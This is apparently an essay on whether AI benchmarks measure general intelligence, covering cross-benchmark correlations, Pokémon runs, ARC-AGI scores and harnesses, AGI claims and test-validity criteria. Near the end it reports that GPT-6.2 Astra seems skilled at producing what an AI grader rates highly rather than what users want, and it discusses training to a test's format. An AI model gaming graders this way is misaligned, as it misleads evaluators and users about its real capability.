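Some of the difference between models and people comes from how precise the tests were. Models do not get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Noise can lower the correlation even between tests of similar abilities. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions. The models got only about 32% of these questions right, and guessing would have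 got 25%, so luck probably had a lot to do with their rankings.

None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which is a large part of human intelligence tests and of Pokémon. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI. A general factor describes how individuals differ, not how capable they are. Researchers have found one in dogs and deer, so finding one in language models does not show that these models are near human level.

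Epoch AI compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same area and 0.68 for benchmarks in different areas. So on average, a coding benchmark predicts rankings in another area nearly as well as in coding, although some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

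This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the method places each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty, D, on the same scale. The relation between them follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The parameter *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. Fitting the curves to all the known scores gives the values of *C*, *D* and *a*.

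This method would produce a single number per model even if the abilities were unrelated. The evidence for a general factor is Epoch AI's report that the number predicts the original scores well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the index measures a tendency to score high on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

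Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the main factor. It applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It fills in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, including 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.27 for Balrog, a set of games, so scores for fixing software and playing games both tend to rise with scores on the other benchmarks.

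The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were relatively good at the tasks agents do on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and GPT-5 came last, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents.

### Shared ability or shared growth

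Epoch AI describes two different situations that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

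The toy calculation could give exactly the same result if scores rose together only because some developers have bigger budgets. Suppose that 70% of the variance in each of three test scores comes from a developer's overall budget for computing, data and staff, and the other 30% from choices that affect only that test. The tests then correlate at 0.7, and the first factor accounts for 80% of the variance. But among models with the same budget, a high score on one test doesn't help predict scores on the others.

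Time has a similar effect, because older models are worse at nearly everything. Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short coding problems. The first factor accounted for 90% of the variance.

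Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone had accounted for 47–72% of the variation in each benchmark. With that trend removed, the first factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. So the general factor is not simply a result of comparing old models with new ones.

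But models of the same age also differ in size and cost. Claude 3 came in three sizes, and a company expects its largest model to do better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, so size accounts for about 29% of the variation in that score. Neither study measured the quality of the training data or the effort that went into each ability. If developers improved these for many abilities at once, that could explain much more of the variation.

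The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the general factor. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the next six months. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise, for example by training some models to reason at length before answering. This explanation may be right, but each period has only seven models with complete scores, and scores near the top of a benchmark vary little, which weakens correlations. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor's share fell to 64% after September 2024, but that figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it confirms nothing.

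Krakauer also argues that gains in one ability came at the expense of another, because most correlations turned negative once he had removed the general factor. Much of this effect follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by low scores on others. With five equally variable scores, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no ability traded off against another, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, coding with school arithmetic and competition mathematics with graduate science, are more informative because they suggest that there are narrower abilities beneath the general factor.

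### Tests that may measure the same thing

High correlations between benchmarks are good evidence that different abilities rise together only if the benchmarks measure different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, 48 of which were usable for the main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not.

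Desai and colleagues also hid a fifth of the models' individual answers and tried to predict whether they were right or wrong. They did this once with a single ability for each model across two benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge improved the predictions by only 0.011. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

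These results could reflect a strong general ability, but they could also arise because the benchmarks are less varied than their names suggest. In one test of social bias, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the models' accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

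How a test is marked also matters. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those with the same answer format produced more similar rankings than their subjects alone would predict, and format was about twice as strong a predictor as subject. Most of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were multiple-choice, so some of their agreement may come from the format. Desai and colleagues used only tasks with one prompt and one reply, so their results do not cover a long game or a coding agent.

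### Pokémon battles as an unusual test

Epoch AI suggests distinguishing between the deep and contingent worlds by testing models on something unusual that they have not trained for and seeing whether their scores follow the general factor. Competitive Pokémon battling is a plausible candidate. Two players choose moves at the same time without knowing everything about each other's team, and luck affects the outcome.

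Karten and colleagues ran a battling contest alongside their Pokémon Emerald speedruns. They scored 16 language models on their expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. These models also appeared in an existing table of 83 models and 49 standard benchmarks, so the researchers could compare the models' rankings at battling with their rankings on each benchmark. The strongest correlation was 0.77, and the average absolute correlation was 0.45. Two dimensions that summarised 91% of the variance in the standard benchmarks captured only 27% of the variance in battling.

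The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard benchmarks. Psychologists find an average correlation of about 0.45 between different mental tests in people, although ignoring the signs makes the average here look somewhat higher. The sample is also very small. For a single correlation of 0.45 among 16 models, the usual 95% range runs from about −0.06 to 0.77, so the true relation could be close to zero or quite strong.

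The 27% is better evidence that battling involves something the other benchmarks miss. The harness described each battle in text, so poor vision cannot be the reason. Karten and colleagues noticed that weaker models often followed a small mistake with more mistakes and lost games they could still have won. Most benchmarks would not reveal this, because their questions are separate. But this comparison covers only battling, not the exploration that gave Claude so much trouble.

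### Rising together at different levels

Two abilities can rise together while one stays far behind the other. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time. By mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

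If one ability is 50 times behind another and both double every four months, the weaker one will take nearly two years (about 5.6 doublings) to reach the stronger one's present level. By then, the stronger one will still be 50 times ahead. The two would correlate almost perfectly across successive models, but anyone who assumed they were at the same level would always overestimate the weaker one by a factor of 50.

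Fields of AI also improve at different rates. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double the time it could drive without a person taking over. An ability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. Self-driving software is a specialised system, so this comparison is more about fields of AI than about abilities within one model.

The absolute times are out of date, and some were rough estimates even in 2025 because many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people take. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. METR also notes that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect rapid progress, which would make abilities seem to rise together more than they do. Management and nursing, for example, are among the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, but their main skills hardly appear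 in any of these benchmarks. In January 2026, METR still said that horizons in different fields vary by orders of magnitude.

### One model at two tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 set a record on SWE-bench Verified but spent days unable to get into a Pokémon gym. This gap is consistent with a general factor, because the factor concerns how models compare with one another, and Opus 4.5 also got further in Pokémon Red than any earlier Claude. Its successor, Opus 4.6, completed more of the MoonBit programs and reached Victory Road in far fewer steps, and Opus 4.7 then finished the game.

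Vision may explain part of the gap, because code is text and Pokémon is shown in small, crude pictures. Epoch AI's second component fits this explanation: Claude models were relatively weak at vision but did relatively well at Factorio, a factory-building game that models play by writing code. If vision were the whole problem, a coding score could still be a fair guide to a model's reasoning. But viewers saw Opus 4.5 walk past the tree that blocked the gym, then recognise the same tree a few minutes later on its way back. Evidently it could see the tree but didn't consider it while looking for an open path.

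METR found a similar puzzle in computer use. In a sample of failures on one benchmark, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had made a sensible plan. But time horizons were also short on another benchmark that gave models the underlying text of web pages.

Memory is a second possible explanation. A coding agent that has forgotten what it did can reread the program, which is an exact record of its work so far. In Pokémon, the screen shows only the player's immediate surroundings, so the model has to rely on its notes for everything else. Opus 4.5 did well when its notes were right, but one wrong assumption in them could hold it up for days. If this explanation is right, a coding score would overstate how well a model does at any long job that leaves no such record, including many office jobs.

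The gap might also come from what Anthropic trained the model to do. Automatic tests make coding easy to practise, and coding agents are among the company's main products. If this were the whole explanation, Claude should not have improved much at Pokémon Red, which Anthropic had not trained it to play as of 2025, according to Engadget. At first, the results fit that prediction. The four models released between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 got no further in the story, though they reached the same point faster. Opus 4.5 got past that point, which suggests that some of the benefit of other training carried over, though the gain could have come from better vision or memory rather than from coding practice.

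Models later improved at both tasks, but this does not show which explanation is right, because each new model changed in many ways at once. A more informative test would give one model the same game as pictures and as text, with and without a reliable record of its progress. The likely cause would be poor vision if using text removed most of the gap, or poor memory if adding the record removed most of it.

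### When a developer trains for one test

A correlation between two tests describes how existing models differ, and it can fail to hold for a model trained in a new way. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.7. A model that scores two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average on the first test should score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the second. But if the developer got the high score by training only on tasks like those in the first test, the second score might not rise at all. How far it rises depends on how well the training generalises, which the old correlation does not measure.

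Coding is especially exposed to this problem because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries as stronger evidence. Even this spending is not decisive evidence, since training on one industry's tasks might help with many others. If it does not, models can still improve in every area, but only while developers can afford to work on each ability separately.

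Unequal preparation can also hide a general ability. A model that has practised one test's format may beat a more capable model that has not, then lose to it on the next test. When researchers give every model the same practice before each test, rankings agree much more closely across benchmarks, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unequal preparation.

Epoch AI uses the curves behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to show what score to expect on each benchmark from a model with a given index value. The curves can also serve as a rough check on a single new model. A coding score far above the curve would be a reason to suspect special training and to expect less of the model elsewhere. But this check requires the model's scores on other benchmarks, and anyone who has those scores no longer needs to infer them from the coding score.

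## Do unfamiliar tasks make a better test?

New tasks would prevent developers from training for a test and models from remembering its answers. Some argue that passing a test is strong evidence of general intelligence if neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for it. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) are the best-documented attempt to build such a test. ARC-AGI has had three versions since 2019, and AI systems have now scored above 90% on all of them, at least under some conditions.

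### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose one pair starts with a hollow green square and ends with the same square filled in yellow. The next pair has two hollow shapes, one with a gap in its outline, and only the closed one turns yellow inside. Most people would conclude the rule is to fill closed shapes. The puzzles require no language or knowledge of the world, only basic ideas such as what counts as an object and what is inside it. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help.

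ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grids, but its puzzles combine several rules. In a harder form of the example, the fill colour might depend on a key in the corner of the grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the series.

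*Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduces a reasoning benchmark based on detective stories, questions whether skill at such abstract puzzles carries over to broader reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 widens the test by replacing the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told the rules or the goal. For example, a key might move a block that stops at every wall until it has passed over a certain square. The player has to discover this by experimenting, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a route. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

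The designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar by avoiding letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Except in the easy opening levels, random play was supposed to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics.

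### How well people do

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two members of the public, usually out of about ten, finished each game on their first attempt, not that a typical person finishes every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

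AI systems get a score based on how many actions they need, not just on whether they finish. For each level, the score is

(h ÷ a)²

where h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and a is the number the system used. A level can earn at most 115%, and later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. A system that finished all five levels with twice as many actions as people would get 25%. One that matched people on the first three levels and never finished the fourth would get 40%, because those levels carry 6 of the 15 shares. A score of 0.5% therefore does not mean that a system won one game in 200.

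In a forum post, momom2 called the comparison between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to get the result they wanted. The two numbers measure different things, which has misled people. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, told his newsletter readers that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), used the game logs to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. That narrows the gap, though 48% is still far above what any language model could score in the spring of 2026.

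### Scores since 2020

The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes little improvement until 2024. Then a contest entry passed 50% by continuing to train during the test on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, also made large gains.

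The second version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for much less time. Leading models scored about 3% on it in May 2025. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score in the foundation's own harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% |
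| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The launch scores were slightly lower at first because the foundation compared systems with the second-best person on each level instead of the median. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best of these initial scores as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

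In a post copied by a Hacker News user, Chollet said he had expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. He said Astra took half as long. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish better systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reviewed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in late November, so September's scores may no longer be the record.

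### Two scores for the same model

Whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated depends on which harness is used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The two harnesses used the same games and model but handled the model's memory differently.

In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same short instructions and no tools. The model can leave itself notes in its reply, which it sees on the next turn, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between turns and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

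OpenAI had complained about the Standard conditions in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh after every action, and the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, turning on the two memory features raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. Opus 5's 30.2% came from private games, which are harder, though some coverage presented Sol's score as beating it.

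Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. A custom harness can add a lot of human insight. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

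The right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models is 62.7%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, including one by the technology site TNW, which corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9% instead measures how well Astra can learn these games when it can remember its own thinking.

That second question seems at least as relevant to general intelligence. The human testers also remembered why they had made their last move, and someone who forgot their reasons after each turn would probably play badly. Like the notebook in the Pokémon runs, the features are useful for almost any long task, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a skill, as Claude's troubles with its notes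 showed, and the Provider Adapter makes the model depend on it less.

The detailed results suggest that memory mattered more than extra thinking. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps.

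### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

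Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. TechSpot (2026) notes that he had already announced this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, and that he profits from selling the chips these systems run on. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI because its progress in areas such as programming does not show that it has the other abilities AGI requires.

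In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the release, Marcus called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased by how it played the games. Astra wrote compact notes that listed where the objects were, which rules they followed and what to do next, much like a small program. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

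The foundation also declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and in September it described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to claim more. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation acknowledges that the real world is much more complex. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

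Despite their slogans, Marcus, Kamradt and Brockman all think that Astra is a real advance, and none of them needs to deny the scores. They disagree about what AGI means and how far skill at the games extends to other tasks. Forrester's complaint that critics move the threshold is aimed partly at Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI but now relies on ten conditions from a bet, some of which resemble requirements for superintelligence. Even if the complaint is fair to Marcus, it does not support Huang's claim, which nobody can check until he says what he means by AGI.

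Other tests at launch gave mixed results. TNW reports that in tests by the research company Artificial Analysis, Astra made up fewer answers than its predecessor and did better at long office tasks, but did worse at banking support and scientific programming. A large general gain in the ability to learn should eventually improve most of these results, though perhaps not at once, because each test also depends on specialised knowledge and on how the developer adjusted the model.

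### Better learners or better preparation

When AI systems saturate a benchmark, they may have gained the ability it was designed to measure, or their developers may have learned to train for its format. Keeping the individual tasks secret does not rule out the second explanation, because a developer who knows the format can produce unlimited similar tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could have happened with the first two versions. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Eventually the private puzzles may differ so little from the ones in training that the model hardly has to adapt. In the paper's view, this did happen, whether or not developers intended it.

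ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It must have seen plenty of ARC material, but some of that material is public and meant for training, so this does not show how much of its score came from practice.

The 2025 ARC Prize contest shows more directly that practice helps. The winning team took a language model with only 4 billion parameters, trained it on artificial puzzles and let it train further during the test. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, more than either version of GPT-5 that Fourati cites, though the models may not have faced the same puzzles. GPT-5 is much more capable overall, so few people would call the small model more generally intelligent.

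There is also evidence of real gains. Language models that answered without first reasoning at length did badly on ARC-AGI-1 and still do. The big improvement came with models that reason, which also became much better at programming. The benchmark had detected an important new ability when it appeared, even if later scores exaggerated its extent.

Changing the format is one way to separate the two interpretations, because practice with the old format should help less with the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both earlier versions of ARC-AGI but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which looks like evidence that it had learned a format. However, a new format can also cause failures that have little to do with learning. The harness that discarded the model's reasoning accounts for some of the low score, and the large grids may account for more. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3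 games using short text strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official benchmark, cleared every level of all five. The translation was imperfect because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that the model could discover hidden rules when it did not have to find them in a picture.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles with hidden rules, provides a closer check. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It also only tied with Claude Fable 5, although Fable-class models had scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 had scored 30%. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of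 this genre, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained it on. ARC Prize, which studied the records of the official games, attributed Opus 5's gains to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so learning speed seems like stronger evidence. Counting actions measures that speed only within the game, and leaves out everything the model learned in training. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. This result rules out blind trial and error, but a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also need few actions.

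An extremely low count can be a sign of preparation. Nobody can know the rules of an unfamiliar game without trying something, so a player who acts on the right rules from the start has either guessed well or seen something similar. To tell the difference, researchers could compare how quickly a model learns games with familiar rules and games with strange ones, using games that people find equally hard. A model that learns well in general should slow down on the strange ones only about as much as people do.

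Cost is useful in a similar way. Astra's best run in the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a human tester earned about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one completed. A high cost can mean that a system is using a lot of computation to make up for poor understanding. A low cost is harder to interpret, because systems that learn well and systems that have rehearsed the task both play cheaply. A sharp rise in cost when only the format changes would suggest rehearsal.

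The clearest evidence would be a high score on a new format from a model finished before the format was announced. Developers could not have targeted that format, whatever else they had trained the model on. AI GameStore's supply of newly made private games could provide such a test. In the best-documented case so far, the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, even though its designers had released a preview eight months earlier.

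### When nobody can find such tasks

Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the ARC benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so on this view each one shows that a gap still exists. When AI systems solve one version, the designers look for another gap, and the criterion is met only when they can no longer find one.

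This deals well with training for a format, because a developer can prepare for existing tasks but not for all the tasks people might think of next. It also makes repeatedly replacing benchmarks look less like moving the goalposts, because each new benchmark is a different example of the same goal.

The main difficulty is knowing when to stop looking for gaps. A single new task can show that a gap exists, but failure to find one may only mean that the designers lacked time or imagination. Suppose one task format in ten would expose a gap. Designers who tried 20 formats at random would have a 12% chance of finding none (0.9²⁰). Designers do better than chance because they look for weaknesses on purpose, but nobody knows how much better, and the AI systems change while they look.

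The criterion also depends on what "easy" means. ARC-AGI-3 applies the word loosely, since it includes games that only about two people in ten could finish. A stricter standard, such as nine people in ten, would leave fewer tasks and let a system qualify sooner. Task length also matters. The testers spent at most half an hour on each game, but many things that people find easy take much longer, such as remembering over several months what a colleague prefers. Designers can hardly check hundreds of tasks like that, so a system could still fail at them after designers had run out of short puzzles that it couldn't solve.

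Some gaps may have nothing to do with intelligence, like a blind person's inability to play Pokémon Red from its screen. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks count, which brings back much of the argument about definitions that the criterion was supposed to avoid.

For now, such tasks do not seem especially hard to find. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely difficult problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, which human assistants manage every day. He bases this on his own experience and other users' reports, and turning the complaint into a fair test would take some work. ARC Prize is considering a different direction for its next benchmarks, including tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. Most people could not improve an AI system, so a system that failed the self-improvement test would not necessarily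 lack any ability that ordinary people have.

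## What a sufficient test must satisfy

Pokémon runs, coding benchmarks and ARC-AGI-3 all fall short as sufficient indicators of general intelligence. They do so for different reasons, and each reason suggests something that a better test would need. Together they give nine criteria:

1. a stated definition of what the test measures
2. tasks that cover everything in the definition
3. tasks that developers have not trained the system to do
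4. a harness that is public and the same for every system
5. results from people who took the test under the same conditions
6. scores that take account of time, cost and practice
7. enough runs to rule out luck
8. evidence that scores predict performance on tasks outside the test
9. conditions, including the pass mark, that the testers set in advance

Most of these requirements come from test theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well tests work. It distinguishes several kinds of validity. A driving test, for example, has content validity if it covers all the important parts of driving, so a test of only parking would lack it. It has convergent validity if people who do well on it also do well on other driving tests, and discriminant validity if the results don't depend on an unrelated skill, such as reading small print. It has criterion validity if the results agree with an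 outside standard, for example if people who pass later have fewer accidents. All four are evidence of construct validity.

### Defining the ability and covering it

A test's makers must explain what it is supposed to measure before anyone can tell whether it leaves something out. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

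Coverage was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to get. Such material can be subtly unrepresentative. For example, contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so its problems use numbers that are manageable by hand. A model's score on old AIME papers is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

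These percentages are approximate, because a second expert reviewed only 46 of the papers and the two reviewers agreed only moderately. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and arguments about AGI often rely on those.

The definition of AGI determines which tasks belong in the test. OpenAI's definition requires a sample of paid work, while Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires tests of ten mental abilities. Bean and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree on a definition, test makers should at least state what would not count. Repeating a memorised answer, for example, would not count as reasoning.

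### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose testers have defined a population of tasks and can draw from it at random. If a system fails a proportion p of all the tasks in the population, its chance of passing n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A system with a higher failure rate than this would pass all n tasks less than 5% of the time.

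| Tasks passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that passes one task could still fail almost every other task in the population. Passing a hundred tasks is much stronger evidence, and if it failed one of the hundred instead, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would rise only from 3% to 4.7%.

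The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the hundred tasks are ten variations on each of ten ideas, and a system that can do one variation of an idea can do the other nine, the record counts as only ten tasks and the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to the population the tasks came from. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 games. If those were a random sample of the games ARC Prize's designers might make, a system that finished all of them would have an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate for games of that kind. The result would not bound its failure rate at office work.

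Even within the right population, a low average failure rate can hide a serious gap. Suppose 2% of office tasks require remembering something for months, and a system fails all of these but passes the rest. It would have a 13% chance of passing 100 random tasks (0.98¹⁰⁰). Testers who care about each ability must therefore sample each one separately. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% for each of ten abilities would take 590 tasks without a failure.

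### Goodhart's law

A sample is also much less informative if the system has prepared for it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. For example, teachers who are paid according to exam results have a reason to drill past papers, even if their pupils learn less of the subject.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers try many methods on a popular benchmark and keep those that raise the score. Over time, the methods they keep become particularly well suited to that benchmark, even if no model has seen the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks secret and checking for contamination. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals.

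Secret tasks are less useful if developers can predict how the testers will mark them. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Such a system could do well on unseen tasks if an AI marked them.

Some tests are so badly designed that a system needs no preparation to pass them. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for agents. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Running such an agent through a test is an easy precaution, because systems without general intelligence can pass at least as often as it does.

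### Harness, time and luck

A score depends on the harness as well as the model, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Outsiders therefore need to see the harness, and models need to be compared using the same one. But a shared harness can suit one company's models better than another's, which is a good reason to report a second result in the developer's own harness, as ARC Prize did.

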